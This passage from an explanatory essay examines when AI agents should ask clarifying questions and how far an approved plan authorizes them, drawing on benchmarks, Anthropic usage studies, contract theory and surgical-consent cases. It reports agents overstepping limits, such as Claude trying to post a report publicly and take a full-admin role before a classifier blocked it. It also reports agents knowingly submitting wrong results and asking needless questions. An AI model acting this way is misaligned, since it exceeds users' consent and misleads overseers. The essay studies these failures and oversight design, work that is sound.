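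But marks may also draw attention away from everything else. The Transmitter reports a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms, who looked at cases with and without software that helps detect cancer. The six most skilled readers became worse at finding the difficult cancers when they used it. They may have searched less thoroughly where the software had found nothing. A plan with three marked steps could likewise suggest that the other 37 are safe. If the agent was confident that "R2" meant a mailing preference, it wouldn't have marked step 40.

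Reviewers also rarely find out how well they are doing. If the manager approves 50 harmless requests without reading them, nothing goes wrong, and she has no reason to change her habits. A product could occasionally show users a fake dangerous request, as in the study of paid testers, and tell them immediately if they approved it. This would add interruptions, and many users would hate it, but it would measure how often a team catches dangerous requests, which its approval rate can't do.

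## Can agents tell when they need to ask?

If the charity's agent is confident that "R2" marks a mailing preference, it won't flag the code in its plan, stop at step 25 to ask about it, or save it for a batch of questions. Every policy therefore depends on the agent to recognize at least some of the gaps in its information. The agent can fail to ask when it should or ask when it doesn't need to, and reducing one error tends to increase the other.

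### Counting both errors

Researchers track needless questions with precision, the share of an agent's questions that were worth asking. They track missed questions with recall, the share of the gaps that the agent asked about. Suppose the agent asks the manager five questions. Three are about the giving history, the conflicting lists and the duplicates. The other two are about things it could have looked up, and it never asks about "R2". Its precision is 3/5, or 60%, and its recall is 3/4, or 75%. A combined score, F1, is high only if both are high:

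$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

This agent's F1 score is 67%. An agent that asked only about "R2" would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%, for an F1 score of 40%. F1 treats all gaps as equally important, but the manager would surely prefer the second agent, because its wrong guesses lead only to rework, while the first agent writes cheerful messages to bereaved families.

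*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a cruder measure, which scores whole jobs. An agent gets credit if it asks anything at all during a job with an incomplete goal, even if it asks the manager which font she likes and then finishes the job on four wrong guesses.

### Deleting part of the instructions

To measure recall, researchers have to know where the gaps are. Pu and colleagues created theirs by deleting parts of complete instructions. A language model first split each instruction into small pieces, such as a file name or a colour code. It scored each piece from 0 to 1 for how badly a wrong value would damage the result (criticality) and how easily an agent could recover the right one (guessability). The researchers then ranked the pieces by

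$$\text{priority}=\text{criticality}\times(1-\text{guessability})$$

The name of a file the agent must create might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because nobody could guess it. The name of a file it must read might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent could look in the folder. The model deleted one or two pieces from each instruction and fixed the grammar. Agents then attempted each shortened task several times to show how much the missing information mattered.

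These attempts also exposed deletions that had left no visible gap. If someone shortens "find me all users between the ages of 18 and 34" to "find me all users", the result is a complete request for something else. Pu and colleagues dropped such cases, including 18 of the 233 shortened versions they made from 13 office tasks. Dropping them was fair to the agents, but people do write requests like this, and no agent could tell from the words that something was missing.

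The final set had 285 tasks, with 100 each from MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro and 85 from TheAgentCompany. Agents could question a simulated user, which was a language model given the original instructions. It answered questions about the deleted pieces and told the agent to use its own judgment on everything else. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model asked a question. It also shows how many percentage points the simulated user added to the share of tasks the model solved at least once in three attempts.

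| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | asked in 97%, gained 32 | 87%, gained 6.5 | 81%, gained 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%, gained 31 | 48%, gained 7.1 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, gained 32 | 79%, gained 5.9 | 11%, gained 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, gained 26 | 18%, gained 4.8 | 12%, gained 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, gained 21 | 32%, gained 4.2 | 0%, lost 1 |

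(Some of these figures are shaky. Another table in the paper puts Gemini 3 Pro's gain on MCP-Atlas at 31 points, and the number of questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked there implies that it asked in about 56% of attempts.)

The same model could ask readily on one kind of work and hardly at all on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often had no need to ask about code, since it solved 79% of the shortened coding tasks without help. But on the 31 coding tasks with the most serious gaps, it solved 45% without the simulated user and 48% with it. GPT-5.2 solved none of those 31 without the user and 71% with it, so the user could supply the missing information when asked.

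GPT-5.2 also asked many questions that achieved little. On MCP-Atlas it asked about 14 for each additional task it solved, compared with about six for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pu and colleagues had a language model check every attempt that included a question for faults. It found needless questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The most common fault in all the models was a poorly constructed question, usually because the agent had put several questions in one message, which is what an agent that batches its questions is meant to do.

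A sentence about the user changed how many questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked. When the researchers told it that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions and its average partial credit rose by 25.6 points. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 and gained 16.7 points. The additional 142 questions brought 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the 124, which suggests that the model mostly dropped its less useful questions when the user was busy. It also asked far more often about serious gaps than about harmless ones, so it could partly tell which gaps mattered, even though it missed many of them.

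### Obstacles that appear during the work

"R2" doesn't appear in the request for the donor job, so an agent can't notice the code until it opens the archive. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested agents on gaps of this kind in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They had people plant three to five obstacles, or "blockers", in each of 150 code repairs and 150 database questions. Some blockers are missing facts. For example, one database question asks for a count of "quick pit stops", but "quick" isn't defined anywhere. Others are ambiguous phrases or contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

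The researchers wanted blockers that an agent could resolve only by asking. Reviewers rejected a blocker if its answer was in the files or if an experienced programmer could guess it, for example that a program usually retries three times after a failure. The team also discarded tasks that models solved more than 5% of the time without asking.

When an agent asks a question, another language model compares it with the list of blockers. It returns the missing answer if the question is about one of them, and otherwise the words "irrelevant question". The agent's score, Ask-F1, combines the precision of its questions with its recall of the blockers. An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. This table covers both kinds of task:

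| Model | Solved in at least one of three attempts | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

When given all the missing information, four models solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of task. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models could do the work but lacked the judgment to ask for help.

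Part of the drop comes from the need to resolve every blocker to solve a task. On the database questions, which have four blockers on average, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of them. If it found each one independently, it would find all four in 0.61⁴, or 14%, of attempts, and at least once in three attempts on 36% of tasks. It actually solved 39%. An agent can therefore find most blockers and still fail most tasks. The donor job also fails if the agent doesn't ask about "R2", however well it handles the other three questions.

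An agent needs to notice a gap and also treat it as a reason to stop. In one run, GPT-5.4 had documentation stating that the database had no "economic_resilience" column, but it used that column to represent "stable economic conditions". Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that something was wrong and carried on. In eight of the 20 database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it had clear evidence that its result was wrong and submitted it anyway, although it could have asked.

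### Newer models

These scores are out of date. On the HiL-Bench ranking published by Scale Labs, which includes models from September 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. The ranking doesn't label its scores, but those of its older models match the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, as listed on the benchmark's own page, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. The best model in the paper solved 29%, so in a few months models seem to have overcome much of the weakness that Trinh and colleagues described. But this score doesn't penalize needless questions, and without the new models' precision, we can't tell whether they ask better questions or just more of them.

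Other tests from October 2026 show less progress. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone-operating agents on requests with missing details. The agents can work out some of these details from the user's history but have to ask about the rest. No agent asked about more than 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply, and 60% to 77% of the questions asked were necessary. Adding a stage for clarifying questions led agents to ask about more of those details and complete more tasks, but a smaller share of their questions were necessary.

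An agent that is required to ask questions may still ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench*, where only 24% of questions concerned something the user had left out, also tested GPT-6 Astra with a requirement to ask at least one question before acting. Its average score on requests in the simulated users' own words fell from 0.434 to 0.421. On website tasks with the original, complete instructions, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472 because the simulated users replied with conditions that weren't part of the task. Questions could have prevented only some of the failures. In 60% of the cases where a model did worse on a user's own wording than on the original request, it had acted on everything the user mentioned but still got something wrong. In only 17% did it lose points solely on things the user had never mentioned.

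Missing rules may be the hardest gaps for agents to notice. *AM-Bench* tests five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on versions of 48 tasks that leave the goal, context or constraints vague or missing. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, it fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that kept to the intended rules fell by 73 points. An agent without a goal notices something is missing because it gets stuck, but one that doesn't know a folder is off limits just opens it. The researchers estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them finish much of the work they had left undone but would prevent few of the rule violations.

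### How often agents ask in practice

In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic compared 500,000 Claude Code sessions by task difficulty. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted Claude more as tasks got harder, but the increase was smaller. Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but an agent with no such sense could produce the same pattern. An agent that asked one pointless question every 20 steps would ask two during a 40-step job and four during an 80-step job. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks.

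Claude's reasons for stopping also don't show whether it needed to ask. In 21% of cases, it stopped to collect test results or other diagnostic information, some of which it could perhaps have found itself. It also stopped to request clarification, access or approval, and to offer choices between approaches. Such a choice may be one the user wants to make, or a technical detail on which any answer would do. Asking about such a detail has no value under the value-of-information rule, but a count of questions still includes it.

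Users' interruptions roughly indicate what Claude failed to ask. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because users had changed their minds about what they wanted. Some of the missing context must have been the answer to a question Claude should have asked. But users can correct only the guesses they notice, so the interruptions don't measure how many gaps Claude missed. To measure that, researchers would have to show users the decisions Claude made without consulting them and ask which were wrong.

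Experienced users leave more of this to the agent, though they also interrupt it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Over a similar range, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to people watching for trouble instead of checking each action. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely. Watching also works only while the user is there. If the manager has gone back to her grant application, she won't learn that the agent should have asked a question until she sees the result.

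### Training an agent to ask

Most tests of agents give full marks for a lucky guess, so a model trained to do well on them has little reason to ask. Trinh and colleagues tried rewarding questions directly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned the most reward more likely. On a task with *k* blockers, the model's reward was

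$$R=0.3\,h-0.1\,m+\frac{d}{k}$$

where *h* is the number of questions that hit a blocker, *m* is the number that were irrelevant or repeated, and *d* is the number of different blockers found. The simulated user already sorts questions into relevant and irrelevant ones, so nobody had to grade them by hand.

These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it asks. If there are four blockers, a question that finds a new one gains 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a useless one loses 0.1. Asking is worthwhile if the question has a better than 15% chance of finding a new blocker, so the model can ask about five useless questions for every useful one and still gain overall. That would be far too many for a busy manager. A designer who wanted fewer questions could raise the penalty to 0.55, and the model should then ask only when it has at least an even chance of finding a new blocker.

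The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others, separately for code and databases. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved, even though the reward didn't count whether the model completed the task. A model trained only on database questions also asked better questions about code, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues see this as evidence that knowing when to ask is a general skill.

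That may be part of it, but the code and database tasks also have a lot in common. Each has three to five blockers, so a model can learn that something is always missing and keep asking until it has found several things. Training on these tasks gives it no practice in carrying out a complete request without asking questions, so it might ask three questions when told to correct a misspelt heading. With 30 test tasks in each group, one more success also raises the score by more than three points.

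*CLEAT* (2026) presents another training method and tests it on both vague and complete instructions. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Across both kinds, it was right about whether to ask 83.95% of the time. Its accuracy on complete instructions must have been below that average, so it asked needlessly on more than 16% of them. In *CLEAT*'s comparison, other methods that asked at similar rates differed widely in accuracy, which is a good reason to include complete instructions in both training and tests.

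Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. It doesn't describe its training method in the study, so outsiders can't work out how many needless questions Anthropic tolerates.

### Users who always know the answer

The simulated users in these tests reply at once, unlike a manager who is busy finishing a grant application. Questions neither delay the agent nor interrupt the user's work, so a model can score well even if it asks at moments that would be terrible for a real person. The tests show whether an agent asks, but give little evidence of whether it asks at the right time. Gulati and colleagues also measured when the first question came in their sessions, and it often came late.

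Simulated users also know what they want. Every blocker in HiL-Bench has a single predefined correct answer. But the charity's manager may not have decided whether to keep the full giving history, and may have forgotten what "R2" means. If a user gets one answer in ten wrong, an agent that asks about all four blockers will get four correct answers 66% of the time.

When the simulated user replies "irrelevant question", the agent learns that nothing important is missing at that point and can move on. A person would probably just answer the question, and might invent a preference on the spot. The simulated user can also be too strict. When Trinh and colleagues compared its decisions with people's, it had rejected about 9% of the relevant questions. It also credits a message with at most one blocker, even if the message covers two, so an agent that bundles its questions loses recall. An agent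 trained on this signal would learn to ask one thing at a time, which could make it worse at batching.

Real users may leave more out of their first requests than simulated ones do. *PersonaCUABench* cites a study in which 451 people took the place of the simulated customers in a widely used test. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. Agents that learn mainly from simulated users may therefore get too little practice with incomplete requests like "move our donors to the new system".

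### Foreseeing a gap and noticing one

Plan approval requires the agent to foresee the gaps, and how well it can do that depends on how much it can look at first. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases or their documentation, it asked about only 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore. Its recall fell least for contradictions, probably because a careful reader can often spot them in the request itself. An agent that drafted its plan from the request alone would miss most of the gaps. But this is a stronger argument for investigating before planning than for giving up on plans, since an agent can also do much of this exploration in plan mode.

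Planning also seems to make agents ask more, but not more selectively. Pu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 attempt the office tasks with and without explicit planning. Without it, the model asked in 74% of attempts when the missing piece was essential and 58% when it was harmless. With planning, those rates were 77% and 88%. There were only 15 harmless cases, so the reversal may be due to chance, but a manager who requests a plan should expect some unnecessary questions.

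Mid-task questions require less foresight, because the agent encounters the two Robert Hales as it works and doesn't have to anticipate them. It still has to notice that merging them is a decision and stop, even though every command is succeeding and the next step is ready to run. Batching requires the agent to notice just as much and to track which later steps depend on each guess. If it takes "R2" for a mailing preference without realizing that this is a guess, it won't add the code to its queue of questions, and the rule against irreversible steps while questions are open won't apply at step 40.

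None of this helps with a rule that the agent has no reason to suspect. Suppose some donors have told the charity never to write to them, and only the manager knows this. The agent can't foresee the problem or discover it while working. The manager will catch it in time only if she sees "send a message to every donor" in the plan and remembers those donors.

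## What does an approved plan permit when circumstances change?

Suppose the charity's manager has read the 40 steps, answered the agent's questions and approved the plan. At step 15, the new system rejects the import file. The agent can think of three workarounds, none of which are in the plan. Whether it has to ask her depends on the scope of authorization, which is the set of actions her consent covers. If she consented only to the steps as written, the agent must stop at every obstacle, but if she consented to getting the donor records into the new system, it can do almost anything that achieves this.

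### Four kinds of departure

If the plan says to import 500 records at a time but the system accepts only 200, her consent plausibly covers the smaller number, because the agent chose the original number and she had no reason to care about it. But suppose the plan merges records only where name, address and date of birth all match, and half the old records have no date of birth. Dropping the date of birth condition to keep the work moving is a small edit, but it may merge the two Robert Hales. She may have approved the merge only because of that condition, so the agent should ask before changing it.

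The agent may also reach the same result by different means. If the file upload fails, it can send the same records through the connection the new system provides for other programs. Her consent probably covers this, as long as the agent already has permission to use that connection. Her consent doesn't cover uploading the file to a free conversion website, even if the import then works, because an outside company would get the donors' names and addresses.

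A third kind of departure affects more people or data than the plan named. In the archive, the agent finds a list of 600 volunteers and moves it too, since the new system has room. The manager approved a plan about donors, though the agent may see the addition as extra help. The volunteers may have given their details for a different purpose, and the manager would have considered that if the plan had mentioned them.

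A new side effect is the hardest departure from a plan to notice, because every step can still go as planned. Suppose the new system emails a receipt whenever someone adds a gift to it. When the agent imports the giving history, thousands of donors get receipts for gifts they made years ago. The manager approved the import only as the plan described it, and that description didn't include receipts. Her approval might cover a side effect that stays inside the system and is easy to reverse, such as an extra log file, but it can't reasonably cover emails to donors.

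Following the plan exactly can also go beyond what she agreed to. If a colleague moved most of the donor records to the new system last month, the 40 steps will duplicate those records. She approved the plan believing the new system was empty, so the agent should check with her again even though it could carry out every step.

### A failed upload and a billing role

Anthropic's August 2026 post on auto mode describes two cases in which Claude departed from what the company's staff had asked for. In one, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. Whoever chose the internal drive had also chosen who could read the report, perhaps without thinking about it, so the switch would have changed the audience as well as the means of putting the report online.

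In the other, the request for read-only billing access mentioned earlier, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, which would have included permission to read the bills. A plan might have described the step as "grant access to billing data", and the choice of role would have looked like a detail. But that role would have extended access from billing data to everything in the account.

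An agent that checks only whether a substitute completes the step would accept both of these. It should also compare the substitute with the approved step on who can see the result, whether anyone can undo it and what access remains afterwards. The user in the billing case stated the limit by asking for read-only access, but the user in the upload case only implied it by naming the drive, so the agent can't rely on users to state their limits.

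Anthropic presents both cases as successes for the classifier and doesn't report whether either task began with an approved plan. The cases show what agents do when a step fails or a request is slightly harder than it looks, but not how often they do it or how well an approved plan would have restrained Claude.

### What changes when the user presses "approve"

When users approve a plan in Claude Code, they also choose the permission mode for the work. The Anthropic documentation contains no rule that confines Claude to the steps in the plan. If the user started the session with permission to skip all checks, choosing the first approval option lets Claude work with almost no prompts for the rest of the session, even on steps that were not in the plan.

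Agentforce Vibes and Grok Build work in much the same way. In Agentforce Vibes, clicking "Approve Plan" switches to Agent mode and runs the plan. Salesforce doesn't mention any software that stops the agent from working on the plan's non-goals. According to xAI, Grok Build shows the user a plan for review even in the mode that approves everything else, but it stops blocking edits to other files once she approves the plan. Both products, like Claude Code, therefore restrict changes mainly before approval. Claude Code doesn't enforce even that restriction in terminal sessions that can skip all checks. After approval, what the agent can do depends mainly on the permission settings.

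In auto mode, the main restraint is the classifier, which blocks anything that "escalates beyond your request". By default, it also blocks changes such as moving a live database, permanently destroying files that existed before the session, and deleting stored data that the user didn't name. A user can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but only by naming the action and whatever makes it dangerous. Telling Claude that it can "force-push", which overwrites a project's shared history, doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch. The permission normally covers one action, whereas approving a plan lets Claude Code take any action the mode allows.

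The manager can also set a boundary, such as "don't email anyone until I've checked the list". The classifier then blocks matching actions until she lifts the boundary herself, even if Claude thinks the list is fine. This suits step 40 very well, but the classifier finds the boundary by rereading the conversation. It can therefore miss the boundary after Claude Code condenses the conversation to save space, which is most likely in long jobs. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the settings for anyone who wants a guarantee.

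### Fixing the action now or choosing it later

A plan with fixed steps resembles a sales contract, and a plan that sets limits resembles an employment contract. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) compares the two contracts. In a sales contract, a boss and a worker agree now on one action and its price. In an employment contract, they agree on a wage and a set of acceptable actions, and the boss chooses from the set later.

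The employment contract has an advantage because the boss can wait to see which action turns out best. 鵜野 (2020), in *雇用契約は売買契約とどう違うのか*, a Japanese review of Simon's paper, works through the case of two actions, *a* and *b*, where *a* looks better at the start. If both sides measure gains and losses in the same unit, the benefit of leaving the choice open is

$$\Delta=\sum_{s:\,F_b(s)>F_a(s)}p(s)\,\bigl[(F_b(s)-F_a(s))-(c_b-c_a)\bigr]$$

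where *s* is a possible circumstance, *p(s)* its probability, *F* the boss's gain from each action, and *c* the burden of each action on the worker. (Simon uses an integral over continuous values, but the idea is the same.) The sum covers only the circumstances in which the boss would switch to *b*.

Suppose the agent could import the donors by file upload, which saves 20 minutes, or by direct connection, which is equally likely to save 30 minutes or nothing. A fixed plan would specify the upload because it saves more time on average. If the agent can test the connection before choosing, it saves another 10 minutes half the time. But when it uses the direct connection, the charity's staff are locked out of the old database and lose 4 minutes. Leaving the choice open therefore saves 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3 minutes on average.

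If the connection would either save 40 minutes or lose 10, the average saving is the same, but leaving the choice open is worth 0.5 × (20 − 4) = 8 minutes. Waiting is more useful when the outcome is more uncertain. If the lockout takes 14 minutes of staff time in the original example, leaving the choice open loses 0.5 × (14 − 10) = 2 minutes, because the agent still switches whenever the connection is faster for the job.

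These are Simon's two main conditions for an employment contract: the boss can't predict which action will be best, and the worker doesn't much mind which one the boss picks, or is compensated if he does. The contract needs limits because the boss has no reason to consider the worker's burden once they have agreed on the wage. As 鵜野 explains, if the boss could be relied on to consider it, both sides would do best with no limits. In the last example, an agent that counted the staff's 14 minutes would stay with the upload. The manager should therefore set limits mainly on things she cares about and the agent may overlook.

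In an extension of the model, the parties to a contract should fix a term in advance if their interests clash sharply or there is little uncertainty about it. Otherwise, they should leave it to whichever side cares more about getting it right. In the donor job, the manager would fix who may receive messages, let the agent choose the number of records per import, and decide the doubtful merges herself.

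If the manager approves limits and the agent chooses within them, the agent takes the boss's role in Simon's model by making the choice, and she takes the worker's by bearing the consequences. If she insists on making every choice later herself, the roles return to normal. The model then implies that she should fix nothing in advance, because the agent presumably doesn't mind which steps it carries out. This is bad advice because the model assumes that the boss can give orders without losing any time, whereas the manager loses about 7 minutes each time the agent interrupts her for a decision.

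The agent also knows less than Simon's boss, who learns his own gains before picking the action that suits him. The agent may learn how fast the connection is without learning that the staff need the old database on Thursday afternoons. It might choose badly while trying to serve her, so trusting its intentions isn't enough.

The manager also lacks the leverage an employer usually has over a worker. Raith (2023), in *Employee or Contractor?*, points out that the law doesn't enforce a boss's authority. Workers obey because they want to keep their jobs, and the wage has to be high enough to make the jobs worth keeping. An agent has no wage to lose, so the software has to enforce the limits.

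Raith also rejects the idea that authority is naturally better for adapting to change. An independent IT specialist will work on the database instead of the website if that is what the client needs today, just as an employee would. But the specialist can decline or ask for more money, and the specialist and client may fail to agree even when a deal would benefit both. Simon leaves out this option of agreeing on each task as it arises. For an AI agent, it would mean asking again at every change.

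### When the patient is asleep

A surgeon may also discover that an agreed plan no longer fits and be unable to ask the patient. American courts have disagreed about what the surgeon may then do.

In *Mohr v. Williams*, decided by the Supreme Court of Minnesota in 1905, a woman had agreed to surgery on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her right ear was better than he had expected and that her left ear was worse than the right, so he operated on the left ear instead. The court accepted that he did so skilfully, but Judge Brown held that consent allows a surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". He made exceptions for emergencies and for dangerous conditions that a surgeon discovers during the agreed operation. The second exception didn't clearly help this surgeon, because he had examined the left ear separately after deciding that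 the agreed operation was unnecessary. A jury still had to decide whether she had in fact consented, as Lewis (1906) recalled in *Mohr v. Williams* when the case returned to the court.

The patient had asked her family doctor to be in the room. He confirmed the diagnosis and didn't object, but he was there to calm her, and there was no evidence that he could consent to a different operation on her behalf. Auto mode's classifier has somewhat more authority, because the user chose to have it review actions. But the user chose it to stop dangerous actions, so when it allows an action, that doesn't show that the user wants it.

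Half a century later, the Supreme Court of North Carolina read consent much more broadly in *Phoebe G. Kennedy v. Dr. Fountain Parrott* (1956). A surgeon removing a patient's appendix found enlarged cysts on her left ovary and punctured them. Chief Justice Barnhill held that consent to a major internal operation is general unless there is evidence otherwise, so the surgeon may treat any diseased condition he finds in the area of the incision if sound practice requires it. But the rule applies only while the patient can't consent and nobody with authority to consent for her is immediately available.

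Barnhill based this on a change in circumstances. The old, strict rule dates from before anaesthesia, when the patient was awake and the surgeon could simply ask. A modern surgeon can't complete the diagnosis until the patient is unconscious and he has opened her up. To get consent, he would have to leave her on the table while he looked for a relative, or close the incision and tell her about the cysts when she woke up.

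An agent's situation is usually closer to that of the older surgeon. It can stop at step 15 without harming the records, and the manager will be back after lunch. The agent can read her consent broadly only if she is unavailable and waiting would do real harm, as it would if the agent had switched off the old donation page and the new one didn't work yet. Even then, the agent should do only what is needed to make the situation safe, such as switching the old page back on.

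*Liability of a Surgeon for the Extension of an Authorized Operation*, a 1956 student note in the *Duke Bar Journal*, examines several tests that courts might use, and each has a counterpart for agents. If the test is "good surgery", the profession decides how far patients' consent reaches, though patients don't know what surgeons usually do. An agent that relies on good programming practice has the same problem when its manager doesn't program. A second test limits the surgeon to the area of the incision, which is too mechanical because it can permit serious operations nearby and forbid necessary ones further away. Permission to change anything in one folder is similarly crude, since the donor archive may be in that folder. A third test allows whatever relieves the patient's complaint, but it doesn't specify where the surgeon must stop.

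The note's preferred approach is to weigh the risk and inconvenience of waiting against the risk and lasting loss from going ahead. A surgeon could generally extend an operation unless the patient had forbidden it, since most patients would want the benefit of good surgery. The patient's silence would not be enough if the extension could deprive them of something like their voice or the ability to have children. It seems sensible to treat a manager's silence the same way. The agent can take it as consent to harmless repairs, but not to anything that would cause the charity a loss it can't recover.

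In *Tabor v. Scobee* (1952), a Kentucky case that supports the exception, a surgeon had removed a patient's Fallopian tubes without consent. The court accepted that delay might have been harmful, even fatal, but found there was still time to let the patient and her parent decide. It was inclined to accept implied consent to remove an inflamed appendix found during another operation. An action that causes an irreversible loss can therefore require asking again, even when waiting is risky.

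### Three remedies and what they cost

*Governance of Adjustments*, a paper on adapting contracts to change, compares negotiating each change as it arises, agreeing on a price list in advance, and letting one side decide. A manager approving an agent's plan has similar options. The manager can require fresh approval for every departure from the plan, list in the plan the events that require the agent to ask again, or approve limits and let the agent choose the steps within them.

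Suppose 12 things turn out differently from the plan. Ten are harmless, but two are serious: the volunteer list and the automatic receipts. Each question takes the manager 7 minutes, as before, and writing either a list of events or a list of limits takes her 5 minutes. Assume one of the serious changes matches an event she listed, while both serious changes and one harmless change cross her limits.

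| Remedy | Questions | Manager's time | Serious departures she hears about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh approval every time | 12 | 84 minutes | Both |
| Named events | 1 | 5 + 7 = 12 minutes | One |
| Limits | 3 | 5 + 21 = 26 minutes | Both |

Fresh approval takes the most time and may not be as safe as the table suggests. Most of the questions would be about things like batch sizes, and the earlier study of permission prompts suggests that she would read the later ones less carefully. The agent also has to recognize each departure from the plan. With manual approval, Claude Code avoids this problem by asking about every edit, whether or not it follows the plan, so she would see many more than 12 requests.

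Naming events takes the least time, but it catches only what somebody foresaw. In this example, it saves 14 minutes compared with limits, which is worthwhile only if the departure it misses would take less time than that to fix. Apologizing to thousands of donors for old receipts would take far longer. Unlike limits, though, named events can make the agent ask before it tries to do anything forbidden. If the plan says "stop if you find a code you can't explain", the agent asks about "R2" at step 25.

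Limits can cover surprises that nobody listed. For example, "Change only donor records, contact nobody before step 40, give nobody new access, and keep the originals" would rule out moving the volunteers without mentioning them. But the manager gives up control over everything the limits allow, including choices she might have wanted to make herself. She also has to make the limits loose enough that the agent doesn't keep asking, but tight enough to give useful protection.

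A written limit also works only if the agent can tell that an action crosses it. An agent that doesn't know about the automatic receipts will import the gifts without realizing that it is contacting anyone. The manager can prevent this by turning off outgoing email in the new system until step 40, which blocks the receipts even if no one has thought of them.

Claude Code has settings for some of this. A "deny" rule blocks matching actions in every mode, even the one that skips other checks, and an "ask" rule forces a prompt in auto mode. But Anthropic notes that command rules match the command as written, so the same action in another form may get past them. Someone also has to turn "contact nobody" into rules for the specific tools that send messages, and a charity manager may not know how.

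The person approving a plan can set limits on who and what the job may affect, name a few events that would change her mind, and require fresh approval for steps nobody can undo. Within those limits, the agent can fix details and change its methods without asking. It should return to her if a change would affect new people or data, give anyone more access, cause lasting harm, or remove either a safeguard she relied on or the reason for the plan. Its question should show the old step beside the new one and explain what else would change. For example, if an upload fails and the agent wants to put the donor list on a public website instead, it should say so, because someone who would refuse that request would probably agree if asked only about using "another method."
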